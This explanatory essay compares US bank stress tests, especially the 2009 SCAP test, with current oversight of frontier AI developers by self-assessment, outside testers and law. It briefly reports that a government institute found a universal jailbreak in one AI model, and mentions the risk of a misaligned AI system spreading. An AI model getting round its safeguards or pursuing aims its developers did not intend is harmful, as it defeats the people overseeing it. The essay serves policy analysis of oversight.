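# Bank stress tests with published results as a model for overseeing AI developers

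## What a bank stress test is and why it is proposed for AI

A bank stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a specified bad scenario, usually a deep recession with high unemployment and falling house and share prices. Banks had run such tests on themselves since the 1990s. In early 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, US authorities tested the 19 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks), published each firm's result by name, and made the firms that fell short raise more capital. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, soon made the test annual.

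Some AI policy writers have since considered these tests as a template for overseeing frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of those models comes from the developers, who choose most of the tests, run them and write up the results. Bank stress tests offer more than fifteen years of evidence on whether tests that a public authority designs and publishes would do better, but that evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests measure.

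### Capital, and why a bank fails without it

A bank that has made loans worth 100 might have raised 92 from depositors and other lenders and 8 from its shareholders. It owes the lenders and depositors their 92 whatever happens to the loans, and the shareholders get whatever is left over. The shareholders' 8 is the bank's capital. Capital is a source of funding, though people often picture it as a reserve of cash. In this example, the bank has lent out the 8 along with the 92.

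If borrowers fail to repay 5, the loans are worth 95, the bank still owes 92, and its capital has dropped to 3. The shareholders have lost most of their money, but nobody else has lost anything. If borrowers fail to repay 9, the bank has only 91 to repay the 92 it owes, so it is insolvent. In practice, banks tend to fail sooner, because depositors and lenders who suspect that a bank is close to insolvency withdraw their money while they can. The bank has lent that money for years at a time and cannot give it all back at once.

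Supervisors are public authorities with continuing powers to examine particular firms. They track this cushion as a capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. In that weighting, a government bond may count for nothing and an ordinary business loan in full. If every loan in the example counts in full, the bank has 100 of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 8 percent. The main ratio today counts only common equity (roughly, ordinary shares and retained profits) as capital and is known as CET1. Its minimum is 4.5 percent under Basel III, the international standards that followed the 2008 crisis.

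Now suppose the bank would lose 5 in the supervisor's scenario. Its capital would fall from 8 to 3, leaving a shortfall of 1.5 against the minimum of 4.5. The bank could still pay everyone back, but the supervisor wants it to come out of a recession strong enough to keep lending. For the same reason, the example keeps risk-weighted assets at 100, so the bank can't improve its ratio by shrinking. A loss of 5 is harsh by recent standards. In the annual tests from 2021 to 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2025), the combined CET1 ratio of the participating banks fell by between 1.8 and 2.8 percentage points, though a single bank can do much worse than the combined figure.

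### The four parts of a supervisory test

Anyone can do the subtraction. The difficulty lies in arriving at the 5, and in getting outsiders to believe it.

Michael Barr was at the US Treasury during the 2009 stress test and became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2022. His *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) lists five elements of the 2009 test, four of which make up the core of a supervisory test with public results.

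The supervisor begins by writing one scenario and applying it to every bank. The 2009 scenario was a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices, because investors feared the losses were in housing. A bank that wrote its own scenario would have a strong incentive to pick one it could survive. Even if all 19 banks had been scrupulous, nobody could have compared their results, because each bank would have used a different scenario.

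The supervisor next estimates each bank's losses. Economic models turn the scenario's unemployment rate and house prices into loss rates for each category of loan, and those rates into a figure for each bank. A public authority has taken responsibility for the estimates in every test, but the division of work with the banks has changed considerably. In 2009 the supervisors worked out ranges of loss rates and then discussed with the banks their particular exposures. In the later annual tests, the Federal Reserve has run its own models on data that the banks supply.

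The supervisor then publishes the result for each named firm. Barr treats this as the most important disclosure, ahead of the scenario and the method. Somebody deciding whether to lend to a particular bank learns very little from an industry total.

Finally, a firm that does badly faces consequences. In 2009, ten of the 19 firms had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. In calmer years, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the regulator usually makes a weak bank build capital by holding back dividends and share repurchases.

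Barr's remaining element is a qualitative review of how well each bank plans its capital. For some years, a bank could pass the quantitative test and still fail this review. Much of what one would want to know about an AI developer is also qualitative, such as whether it has sound procedures and follows them.

### How this differs from self-assessment and from examination

In a self-assessment, the firm designs the test, runs it and reports on it. Banks still run such tests, and Judge notes that they give supervisors a separate view of how well a bank manages its risks. A summary of recommendations from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) calls for using self-assessments and supervisory tests at the same time, with banks and supervisors each building their own models. So there can be a case for supervisory tests even if self-assessments are useful.

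The case for publishing stress test results rests on what outsiders can do with them. By the autumn of 2008, Barr recalls, investors wanted to know how much large banks stood to lose on mortgages, and many banks could not give a credible answer because their exposures were too complex and opaque. Investors assumed the worst and sold, which hurt sound banks along with weak ones because the sound banks could not prove they were sound. An honest self-assessment would not have helped much, because investors could not have told it from a dishonest one.

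Private assessors were not an obvious solution either. Credit rating agencies had given top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the firms that issued the securities had paid for those ratings. Anyone who proposes leaving the testing of AI models to auditors hired by the developers has to explain why that would work better.

In an ordinary bank examination, the supervisor's examiners read a bank's internal records and question its managers, and they know far more about it than any investor does. But they keep their findings confidential, generally examine one bank at a time, and look mostly at its present condition. In a speech reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *Stress Testing*, a former Federal Reserve analyst recalls the 2009 test as a revolution in supervision because it added a forward-looking method to this "point-in-time analysis". Publishing the results was just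 as much of a break with past practice. Confidentiality is useful because news of a bad examination could start a run on the bank, but in 2009 it would have left investors knowing no more about the banks than before.

If a government body tested AI models and told only their developers the results, this would be closer to a bank examination than to a stress test in the sense used here.

### From 2009 to 2026

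The first test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), was an emergency measure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests an annual legal requirement, known as DFAST. In 2011 the Federal Reserve carried out its first Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), an annual review of large banks' capital plans in which it could object to a bank's planned payouts to shareholders. In 2020 it moved to a stress capital buffer, a standing requirement on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's own ratio under stress plus a year of planned dividends, and is never below 2.5 percent. For the bank in the example, a minimum of 4.5 percent and a fall of 5 points make a requirement of 9.5 percent before dividends, so a bank with 8 percent is short by the same 1.5 points as before. But the test result now fed into a binding rule, and Barr thinks this took away some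 of supervisors' freedom to judge each bank on its own facts. The binding rule also gave banks something to challenge in court, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. The Federal Reserve responded with plans, which Barr opposed, to seek public comment on its models and scenarios, and rule changes followed in 2026.

### Who has compared bank tests with AI oversight

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together experts from eight fields with long experience of testing, including civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy. It later published a case study on each field, and Judge wrote the one on banks.

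Before the 2009 test, Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from private investors. Judge calls this money critical to the test's rigour and credibility, because regulators hesitate to reveal bad news unless they can contain the damage. If she is right, the test worked partly because of a separate backstop (public money or another prepared remedy for a firm that cannot make up its shortfall). An authority that copied the test without the backstop might be afraid to publish bad results.

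Microsoft itself drew the project's conclusions about AI. Its overview, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity among fields whose rules adapt as conditions change. Microsoft suggests that testing in such fields may serve more to produce useful insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, its policy director Amanda Craig Deckard says her team met the day after the experts' workshop to ask which of the eight fields fitted AI, and found that none applied perfectly.

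Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how AI developers are overseen. It also takes part in the policy debate. Its 2025 white paper on the same case studies makes recommendations to policymakers, and *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces its work with the US and British governments on testing methods. A developer would presumably prefer tests that yield insight to tests that trigger penalties. That does not make Microsoft's reading wrong, but it is hard to accept as a description of the US bank tests, which forced ten firms to raise capital in the first year, could block dividends from 2011, and have set capital requirements since 2020.

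Barr makes a better version of the point. He would cut the link between test results and capital requirements, so that supervisors can keep changing the test and the results stay informative. But he would also raise the requirements by other means to make up the difference, and keep publishing every bank's result. Without those two conditions, the test would do little to discipline banks.

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows much more from bank regulation, but not the stress test. It matches six mechanisms from Basel III with AI counterparts. For instance, living wills, which are plans for winding up a failing bank, become plans for shutting down a dangerous model. Three numerical measures of risk would determine how strict a developer's controls must be. Mehta's grouping of the tools suggests why the six don't include stress tests, which belong with the tools that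 strengthen single institutions. Mehta thinks AI governance already has equivalents of those tools in developers' own safety policies and in evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In Mehta's view, AI governance lacks tools for dealing with risks that build up across several developers at once.

The evaluations that AI developers now design and report themselves seem to fall short of a bank stress test. Both aim to find one firm's weaknesses before events expose them, but no outsider sets the scenario for a developer's evaluation or vouches for its estimates, and the developer decides what follows from a bad result.

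Mehta is more persuasive on how AI developers differ from banks. A bank's capital follows from an accounting identity that an auditor can check (assets of 100 minus liabilities of 92 leaves 8), but no such identity exists for an AI model's capabilities. Banks' creditors and shareholders reprice their risk continuously, so published results can affect market prices, and Mehta sees no comparable market signal for an AI developer. AI capabilities change in weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so a supervisor has less time to think. A central bank can also supply a failing financial system with large amounts of money, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) has spread. Mehta also considers an objection that applies to stress tests at least as much as to the paper's own proposals, which is that ratios and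 tiers borrowed from banking might look rigorous but give false assurance because the conditions that make them work are missing. The paper proposes copying each mechanism's function rather than its form, and treating the new measures as provisional until pilot exercises have tested them, though it reports no such exercises yet.

Others borrow from bank stress tests more loosely. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) cites DFAST as its precedent for having regulators test collections of AI training data against scenarios such as a demographic shift or a sudden change in privacy law. People in AI also often use "stress-testing" to mean attacking a model to see how it fails. This can be useful, but it need not involve a common scenario, a published result or a penalty.

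Applying the bank model to AI therefore requires working out, for each part, what the AI counterpart would be and whether it would work. A supervisor of frontier developers would need an adverse scenario other than a recession that it could apply to all of them. Someone would have to choose a unit of measurement and produce an estimate that outsiders have reason to trust. Publishing the result could inform the public, or it could show attackers where to look. An order to raise a specific amount of capital has no obvious equivalent for a company whose safeguards (the technical and organisational measures that lower the risk from its models) turn out to be too weak.

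## The 2009 test from announcement to new capital

SCAP took about three months, from its first announcement on 10 February 2009 to the published results on 7 May. Firms that fell short then had six months to find the capital. The test was part of a wider Treasury plan to rescue the financial system. The Federal Reserve ran it with two other regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. On 25 February, as they started work, the Treasury published the terms on which it would invest public money in tested firms that could not raise enough privately.

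The fullest outside account is *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Treasury held the public money, but one of its officials told GAO that the department generally took no part in designing or running the test, though the Federal Reserve kept it informed.

### The firms and the two scenarios

Regulators required all 19 US bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008 to take part. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans. They included some firms that few people thought of as banks, such as the insurer MetLife and the car-loan company GMAC, which had become a bank holding company only on 24 December 2008.

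All 19 firms used the same two scenarios, which appear in the Federal Reserve's white paper on the test's design, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (24 April 2009). The baseline followed what professional forecasters expected in February. The "more adverse" scenario determined how much capital each firm needed.

| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
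|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP (%) | −2.0 | 2.1 | −3.3 | 0.5 |
| Average unemployment rate (%) | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Change in house prices (%) | −14 | −4 | −22 | −7 |

Over the two years, house prices would fall by about 27 percent in the more adverse scenario and 17 percent in the baseline. The Federal Reserve wanted the more adverse scenario to be severe but plausible, and it roughly estimated how likely such conditions were. Forecasters' past errors suggested about a 10 percent chance that unemployment would average at least 10.3 percent in 2010, as it did in that scenario. Forecasters' own estimates of their uncertainty implied about a 15 percent chance that growth and unemployment would be at least as bad as in the scenario.

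The economy got worse while the regulators worked. By April forecasters expected unemployment to average 9.3 percent in 2010, half a point above the February baseline, and many observers complained that the more adverse scenario was too mild. Unemployment did run above the scenario's path throughout 2009, according to GAO's figures. But the projected losses also depended on how many borrowers the regulators assumed would default in the scenario, and those assumptions were much harsher.

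### From loss rates to the supervisors' estimate

The regulators gave the firms an indicative range of loss rates for each of 12 types of loan. A loss rate here is the share of a firm's end-of-2008 loans that it would lose over two years because borrowers failed to pay. The last column below gives the regulators' final rates for the 19 firms combined.

| Type of loan | Baseline range (%) | More adverse range (%) | Final estimate, more adverse (%) |
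|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 5–6 | 7–8.5 | 8.8 |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 9–12 | 12–16 | 13.8 |
| Business loans | 3–4 | 5–8 | 6.1 |
| Commercial property loans | 5–7.5 | 9–12 | 8.5 |
| Credit cards | 12–17 | 18–20 | 22.5 |

These are averages over very different loans. Among first mortgages, the more adverse range was 3 to 4 percent for prime borrowers and 21 to 28 percent for subprime borrowers, who have poor credit histories. The regulators drew on past losses at large banks and on statistical models. For home loans they relied more on models of individual mortgages, because recent changes in house prices had made past losses a doubtful guide.

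In early March each firm submitted its own projections of its losses, its income before loan losses, and the reserves it would need at the end of 2010 to cover losses in 2011. A firm needed strong evidence to use a loss rate outside the indicative ranges, especially a lower one. The five firms with more than $100 billion of trading assets also had to revalue their trading positions as if the market movements of the second half of 2008 had happened again, all at once.

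More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts then reviewed the submissions. Most teams examined one type of asset or income at all 19 firms, so those checking mortgages could compare them across firms. The teams collected details such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, ran their own models on the data, and changed a firm's figure where it looked out of line. Their credit card estimates ended up close to the firms' own. For income, they used their own figure whenever it was lower than the firm's. Large differences between firms remained after the adjustments, with final loss rates on first mortgages ranging from 3.4 percent at KeyCorp to 11.9 percent at Wells Fargo.

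Several other choices made the test harsher. The supervisors froze each firm's balance sheet at the end of 2008, which left out income from new and probably safer loans. They generally refused to assume that firms would cut costs as revenue fell. In April the body that sets US accounting standards relaxed its rules for writing down securities. Some of the regulators' staff wanted to use the new rules, but the regulators applied them in the baseline and not in the more adverse scenario. They also counted about $900 billion of assets that firms had kept off their balance sheets and would soon have to bring back.

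Federal Reserve officials told GAO that most of the 19 firms, using the supervisors' economic assumptions, had at first concluded that they needed no more capital. The supervisors found that ten of the 19 did need more. This is about as close as the 2009 record comes to a direct comparison between self-assessment and a supervisory test, and it suggests that a common scenario is not enough if each firm still produces its own estimate. However, this account comes from the officials whose estimates prevailed, and the disagreement does not prove that the supervisors were right. GAO also did not publish the firms' original figures, so readers cannot tell how far they were from the supervisors' estimates.

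### Two capital targets and one large shortfall

In the more adverse scenario, each firm's projected Tier 1 capital at the end of 2010 had to be at least 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and its Tier 1 common capital at least 4 percent. Tier 1 common, a forerunner of today's CET1, is essentially ordinary shareholders' money. The broader Tier 1 measure also counts preferred shares, which usually pay a fixed dividend and take losses only after the ordinary shares have. The distinction mattered in 2009 because the Treasury had already bought $216 billion of preferred shares in these 19 firms, equal to about a quarter of their Tier 1 capital.

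The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May in a companion paper with the same main title, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the more adverse scenario, the 19 firms would lose $599 billion over two years. Their loan loss rate would be 9.1 percent, higher than US commercial banks had suffered in any two-year period since 1921, including the Great Depression. The firms would have $363 billion of income, after additions to reserves, and their existing capital to absorb these losses.

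Ten of the 19 firms fell short, by a combined $185 billion on their end-of-2008 balance sheets. The shortfall dropped to $74.6 billion after supervisors counted the capital the firms had since raised, the deals they had agreed and the profits they had earned. Almost all of it was in common capital. Nearly every firm had enough Tier 1 capital in total, but ten had too much of it in preferred shares and similar instruments. The other nine passed, although the capital counted included the Treasury's investments.

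The ten had until 8 June to submit a plan for supervisors to approve, and until 9 November to have the capital in place.

### Bank of America's result, line by line

The Federal Reserve published a one-page table for each firm. Bank of America had the largest final shortfall, and these are the main lines of its table.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, end of 2008 | 173.2 |
| of which Tier 1 common | 74.5 |
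| Risk-weighted assets | 1,633.8 |
| Losses in the more adverse scenario | 136.6 |
| Losses already recognised on acquired loans | 13.3 |
| Resources other than capital | 74.5 |
| Shortfall on the end-of-2008 balance sheet | 46.5 |
| Less capital actions and first-quarter results | 10.9 |
| Less the effect of a guarantee on some assets | 1.8 |
| Final shortfall | 33.9 |

The $136.6 billion includes $43.5 billion on home loans, $24.1 billion on trading, $19.1 billion on credit cards and $15.7 billion on business loans. Bank of America had already written down some of the loans it acquired in mergers, which reduces the total by $13.3 billion. Its resources other than capital, meaning two years of income less additions to reserves, cover another $74.5 billion. (Its common capital happens to be the same amount.) That leaves a loss of $48.8 billion for capital to absorb.

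Ignoring tax, Bank of America's common capital would drop from $74.5 billion to $25.7 billion, or 1.6 percent of risk-weighted assets. The 4 percent target required $65.4 billion, so the bank would be $39.7 billion short. Its total Tier 1 capital would fall to $124.4 billion, or 7.6 percent, which is still above the 6 percent target.

This shortfall of $39.7 billion is below the published $46.5 billion, and allowing for tax widens the gap. The supervisors taxed profits and losses at 35 percent, which would cut the loss to about $32 billion and the shortfall to about $23 billion. The remaining difference must come from steps that the Federal Reserve described but did not quantify for each firm. It subtracted dividends on preferred shares, limited how much of a future tax saving could count as capital, and added the assets returning from off the balance sheet to risk-weighted assets. An outsider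 could follow the main steps and see which loans caused the losses, but could not reproduce the published figure.

### Two weeks of argument over the figures

The banks saw preliminary results in late April. *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009), a *Wall Street Journal* article that relies largely on unnamed people close to the talks, reported that at least half of the banks objected. Some argued that the Federal Reserve had underestimated their future income, and others wanted credit for deals they had not yet completed. The chairman of Wells Fargo had already publicly called the tests "asinine", and officials worried that the bank might sue. On 4 May, *'Stress test' raises concerns about Wells Fargo's finances* (MPR News, 2009) reported that the government would tell banks the next day how it had decided their appeals.

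The reported preliminary figures look very different from the final ones. The table also gives the starting figure that the Federal Reserve published for each firm, based on the firm's position at the end of 2008.

| Shortfall ($ billion) | Reported before publication | Published starting figure | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | more than 50 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Citigroup | about 35 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
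| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | none | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Wells Fargo's shortfall fell from $17.3 billion to $13.7 billion, and both figures are in the published results. SunTrust reduced its shortfall to $2.2 billion after finding mathematical errors in the Federal Reserve's work. PNC's executives believed on the Wednesday that PNC needed no new capital, but on Thursday morning, the day of publication, the Federal Reserve told them the bank was $600 million short.

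The New Republic's *Why The Final Stress-test Number Came Down* explained the whole fall from $185 billion to $75 billion as the result of negotiations with individual banks. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave a different explanation in a speech that the Federal Reserve (2009) published on 11 May. He said the firms had already raised most of the $110 billion difference or had contracts to do so, and that a smaller part came from first-quarter earnings above what the supervisors had assumed.

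The published tables mostly support Bernanke. Citigroup accounts for $87 billion of the $110 billion reduction, and $58 billion of that reflects its offer to exchange preferred shares for common ones. It had announced the offer on 27 February, before any firm had submitted its projections. Subtracting that $58 billion from Citigroup's starting figure gives $34.5 billion, which is probably the "about 35" in the press. The other nine firms' combined shortfall fell by only a quarter, from $92 billion to $69 billion.

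Regulators still had to decide which deals and earnings to count, and they could be persuaded. Enrich and colleagues reported that Citigroup's executives persuaded the Federal Reserve to count pending transactions. Ross, Rhee and Metrick note in a Yale case study, *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, that regulators took some time to decide to include first-quarter results at all. Bank of America's case is the hardest to check because its reported preliminary figure is higher than any in the published table. A spokesman attributed the reduction to first-quarter results and regulators' mistakes, and denied lobbying. If he was right about the mistakes, letting firms see the figures first made the test more accurate. But outsiders can't tell from the published results whether regulators corrected an error or made a concession.

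The choice of capital measure affected the total shortfall at least as much as the bargaining did. Many analysts had expected the Federal Reserve to use tangible common equity, a stricter measure that counts unrealised losses. One analyst estimated that this would have increased the 19 firms' combined shortfall by more than $68 billion, nearly doubling it. The Federal Reserve could reply that its own guidelines had long favoured common equity within Tier 1, but a supervisor that chooses the measure late in a test invites the suspicion that it looked at the results first.

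### Who supplied the capital

The Treasury's backstop was the Capital Assistance Program, a standing offer of capital that any of the 19 firms could apply for at once. In return, the Treasury would receive preferred shares that could convert into common shares if the firm needed more common capital. It would also consider swapping the preferred shares it already held for the new kind. Regulators went further and said publicly that they would not let any of the 19 fail, MPR News reported.

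No firm used the programme, and the Treasury closed it on 9 November. Ross and colleagues leave open whether firms stayed away because confidence had returned or because they feared the cost and stigma of more government ownership, so the lack of use does not establish that the promise alone was enough.

The firms raised private money quickly. The day after the results, Wells Fargo set out to sell $6 billion of shares and sold $7.5 billion because demand was strong. By the end of September, nine of the ten firms had met their targets. Those nine accounted for $63 billion of the $74.6 billion shortfall, or 85 percent.

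Only part of the $63 billion was cash from investors. In November the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that common capital at the ten firms had risen by more than $77 billion. New shares and similar securities brought in $39 billion, about half of the increase. Another $23 billion came from converting existing preferred shares into common ones, which improves the quality of a firm's capital but brings in no money. Sales of businesses and assets added $9 billion, and the rest came from steps such as lower dividends and from higher income than the supervisors had assumed.

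GMAC was the exception. It had to find $11.5 billion, including $9.1 billion of new Tier 1 capital, partly because nobody knew how the possible bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler would affect a company that financed their cars. The Treasury put in $3.5 billion in May. GMAC could not raise the other $5.6 billion from private investors, and after the bankruptcies proved less costly than feared, the Federal Reserve cut that amount to $3.8 billion. The Treasury paid it on 30 December from a separate fund for the car industry. The programme attached to the test spent nothing, but GMAC still needed $7.3 billion of new public money, and by September 2010 the government owned 56 percent of the company. The $39 billion of new shares probably includes some of this public money, because GAO's figure for what GMAC had raised by November appears to count the Treasury's first payment.

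Over 2009 the 19 firms' common capital rose by half, from $412 billion to $622 billion, while their total Tier 1 capital rose by only 1 percent. The difference is due partly to conversions and partly to repayments, since nine of the 19 bought back their preferred shares from the Treasury in June. The firms mainly replaced weaker capital with stronger capital.

### What GAO found a year later

GAO compared the firms' actual results for 2009 with half of the two-year projections. The firms lost $141 billion on loans, against a projected $229 billion. The supervisors' figures implied a trading loss of about $50 billion, but the five large trading firms reported gains of $57 billion. The official form they filed, however, combines trading gains with income from serving customers. In total, the 19 firms lost $81 billion, against a projected $297 billion.

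This doesn't show that the supervisors overestimated by that much, because their scenario was a recession worse than the one they expected, and parts of it never happened. House prices fell only about 2 percent in 2009, compared with more than 20 percent in the scenario, and losses on first mortgages were 62 percent below half the two-year estimate, the benchmark GAO used. Unemployment did get as bad as in the scenario. Credit card losses presumably depend more on jobs than on house prices, and their actual rate of 10.1 percent was close to the roughly 11 percent that the supervisors' final estimate implies for one year. Halving a two-year figure is also crude, as GAO acknowledged, because losses do not arrive evenly. The comparison is a weak test of the estimates, but its results are fairly favorable to them.

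The totals hide some errors at individual firms. GMAC, the one firm that ended up needing public money, lost more on first mortgages, second mortgages and commercial property in one year than the supervisors had projected for two. On first mortgages, it lost $2.4 billion against a two-year projection of $2.0 billion. A test can be roughly right for an industry and still be wrong about the firm that matters most, which is a problem when the purpose is to publish results by name.

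GAO judged the test mostly favourably. Most of the regulators and bank officials it interviewed thought the process had worked well, given how fast it moved. Some bank officials complained, however, that the Federal Reserve never fully explained how it got from the scenario to its loss estimates, though it expected banks to document every one of their assumptions. Some interviewees also thought that announcing the test in February and giving no results until May might have made investors more nervous in the meantime.

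GAO was more critical of the stress testing done before 2009. The Federal Reserve had required large banks to run their own stress tests since 1998, but officials at several banks admitted that these tests had not been rigorous. Many banks had tested single portfolios rather than the whole firm. At one bank, the finance and risk teams had run separate tests without telling each other. Examinations between 2006 and 2008 had found many of these faults, but the regulators had not pushed hard for the banks to correct them. This record is evidence against self-assessment under light oversight. It is weaker evidence about self-assessment that a supervisor checks properly, because nobody had tried that.

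The Federal Reserve accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. Three were to publish a full comparison after the two years ended, plan for more openness in supervision, and give examiners criteria for judging the severity of a bank's own test. The other two concerned better data for spotting risks and closer coordination among regulators. GAO also recorded disagreement about openness, as some bank officials warned that publishing bad results in normal times, without a Treasury offer behind them, could set off the runs that the 2009 test had avoided.

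### Why nobody can isolate the test's effect

Investors were clearly more confident in US banks by the summer of 2009. Banks and savings institutions sold $0.2 billion of common shares in the first quarter of that year and $63 billion in the second. Insurance against default by the tested firms also became much cheaper. GAO's average price for 12 of the 19 firms rose from 328 hundredths of a percentage point a year at the start of February to 614 at the start of March, then fell to 421 at the start of May and 245 at the start of June.

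Those four numbers are consistent with many different explanations. The price nearly doubled in the weeks around the announcement, so the test may have frightened people. More than half of the fall from March to June came before the results were published, so the results may have hardly mattered, or investors may have already guessed them or been reassured by the Treasury's terms. Economists have since studied share prices in the days around the release, which helps to identify the effect of the figures themselves but not why investors believed them.

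Other things were also helping the banks. The regulators had promised that none of the 19 would fail, the Treasury had $216 billion invested in them, and the FDIC had been guaranteeing new bank debt since November 2008. The Federal Reserve was holding short-term interest rates near zero, which made trading more profitable, and several big competitors had collapsed or sold themselves to rivals. Bank income in the first quarter beat the supervisors' assumptions by almost $20 billion. GAO still concluded that the test had largely met its goal of strengthening confidence in the banking system, and officials at banks, rating agencies and regulators told GAO that publication had helped. In GAO's view, the market data suggested only that publication may have helped.

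Some of these influences also depended on one another. As Judge argues, the Treasury's money made it safer to publish bad results. The results showed how much money the ten firms needed, and the amount was small enough for private investors to supply most of it. If the supervisors had found a shortfall of $500 billion, publishing the results might have had a very different effect.

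## Who tests frontier AI developers now

As of December 2026, frontier AI developers design and run most tests of their own models. A few outside groups test some models with the developers' consent, and the laws in force mostly require developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. No public authority does to these developers all that US supervisors could do to banks in 2009: demand a bank's loan data, replace its loss estimates with their own, publish the result and make the bank raise capital.

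### What developers assess themselves

A developer's self-assessment starts from its safety framework, a policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. (METR is a nonprofit that also evaluates models.) The policies rely on capability thresholds, levels at which a particular ability would pose severe risk without new protections. One threshold might be the ability to substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, its developer promises to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to restrict what users can get the model to do.

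A frontier AI developer tests each new model against its own thresholds and publishes a model report, or system card, when it releases the model. The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, compares the card to the leaflet in a box of medicine. But a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells the medicine. An AI developer sets the thresholds, designs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A bank with the same freedom would choose the recession scenario, loss rates and minimum capital ratio for its own stress test.

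Developers sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. According to Gadinis, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release. Only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it until July, when Anthropic widened access after the federal government signed off. That compares well with the banks of 2009, most of which at first concluded that they needed no more capital. But outsiders hear much less about models that a developer's own tests placed just under a threshold than about models it holds back.

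The timing of the tests is also changing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out measures for three stages: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protections against misuse once the public can use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September of that year, goes further. It calls for developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. If a model can do damage while its developer is still training it, a supervisor who first sees it shortly before release cannot prevent that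 damage.

### Outside testers and the access they get

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with three years' experience testing frontier models. Gadinis writes that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards on almost any request) and published the result. This looks much like part of a bank stress test, because a public authority tested a named firm's product and published an unfavourable finding.

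However, OpenAI did not have to hand over the model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British oversight, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to stop a developer. The AI Security Institute is not asking for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements and wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Because the institute depends on developers for access, it has a reason to be tactful. The published jailbreak suggests that this has not silenced it, but a developer that disliked the publicity could refuse access next time.

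The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, which also works through voluntary agreements. The British institute now lists the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner. This is probably CAISI under a new name, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. CAISI can test models with publicly downloadable weights without permission, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It needs the leading American companies' cooperation to test their closed models. A June 2026 executive order moved the government towards oversight before release, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026).

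Private evaluators have no legal powers, though some get extensive access. In the spring of 2026, METR had access to unreleased models at four developers simultaneously for a month. METR publishes reports on its work, but its access depends on agreements with the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper with contributors from METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

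The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares named firms in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic did well partly because it was relatively transparent, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of external testers. The grades mostly cover companies' practices. They do not estimate what would happen if, say, a criminal group obtained a company's best model, and a failing grade has no legal effect.

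### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority the powers of a bank supervisor. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and they must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

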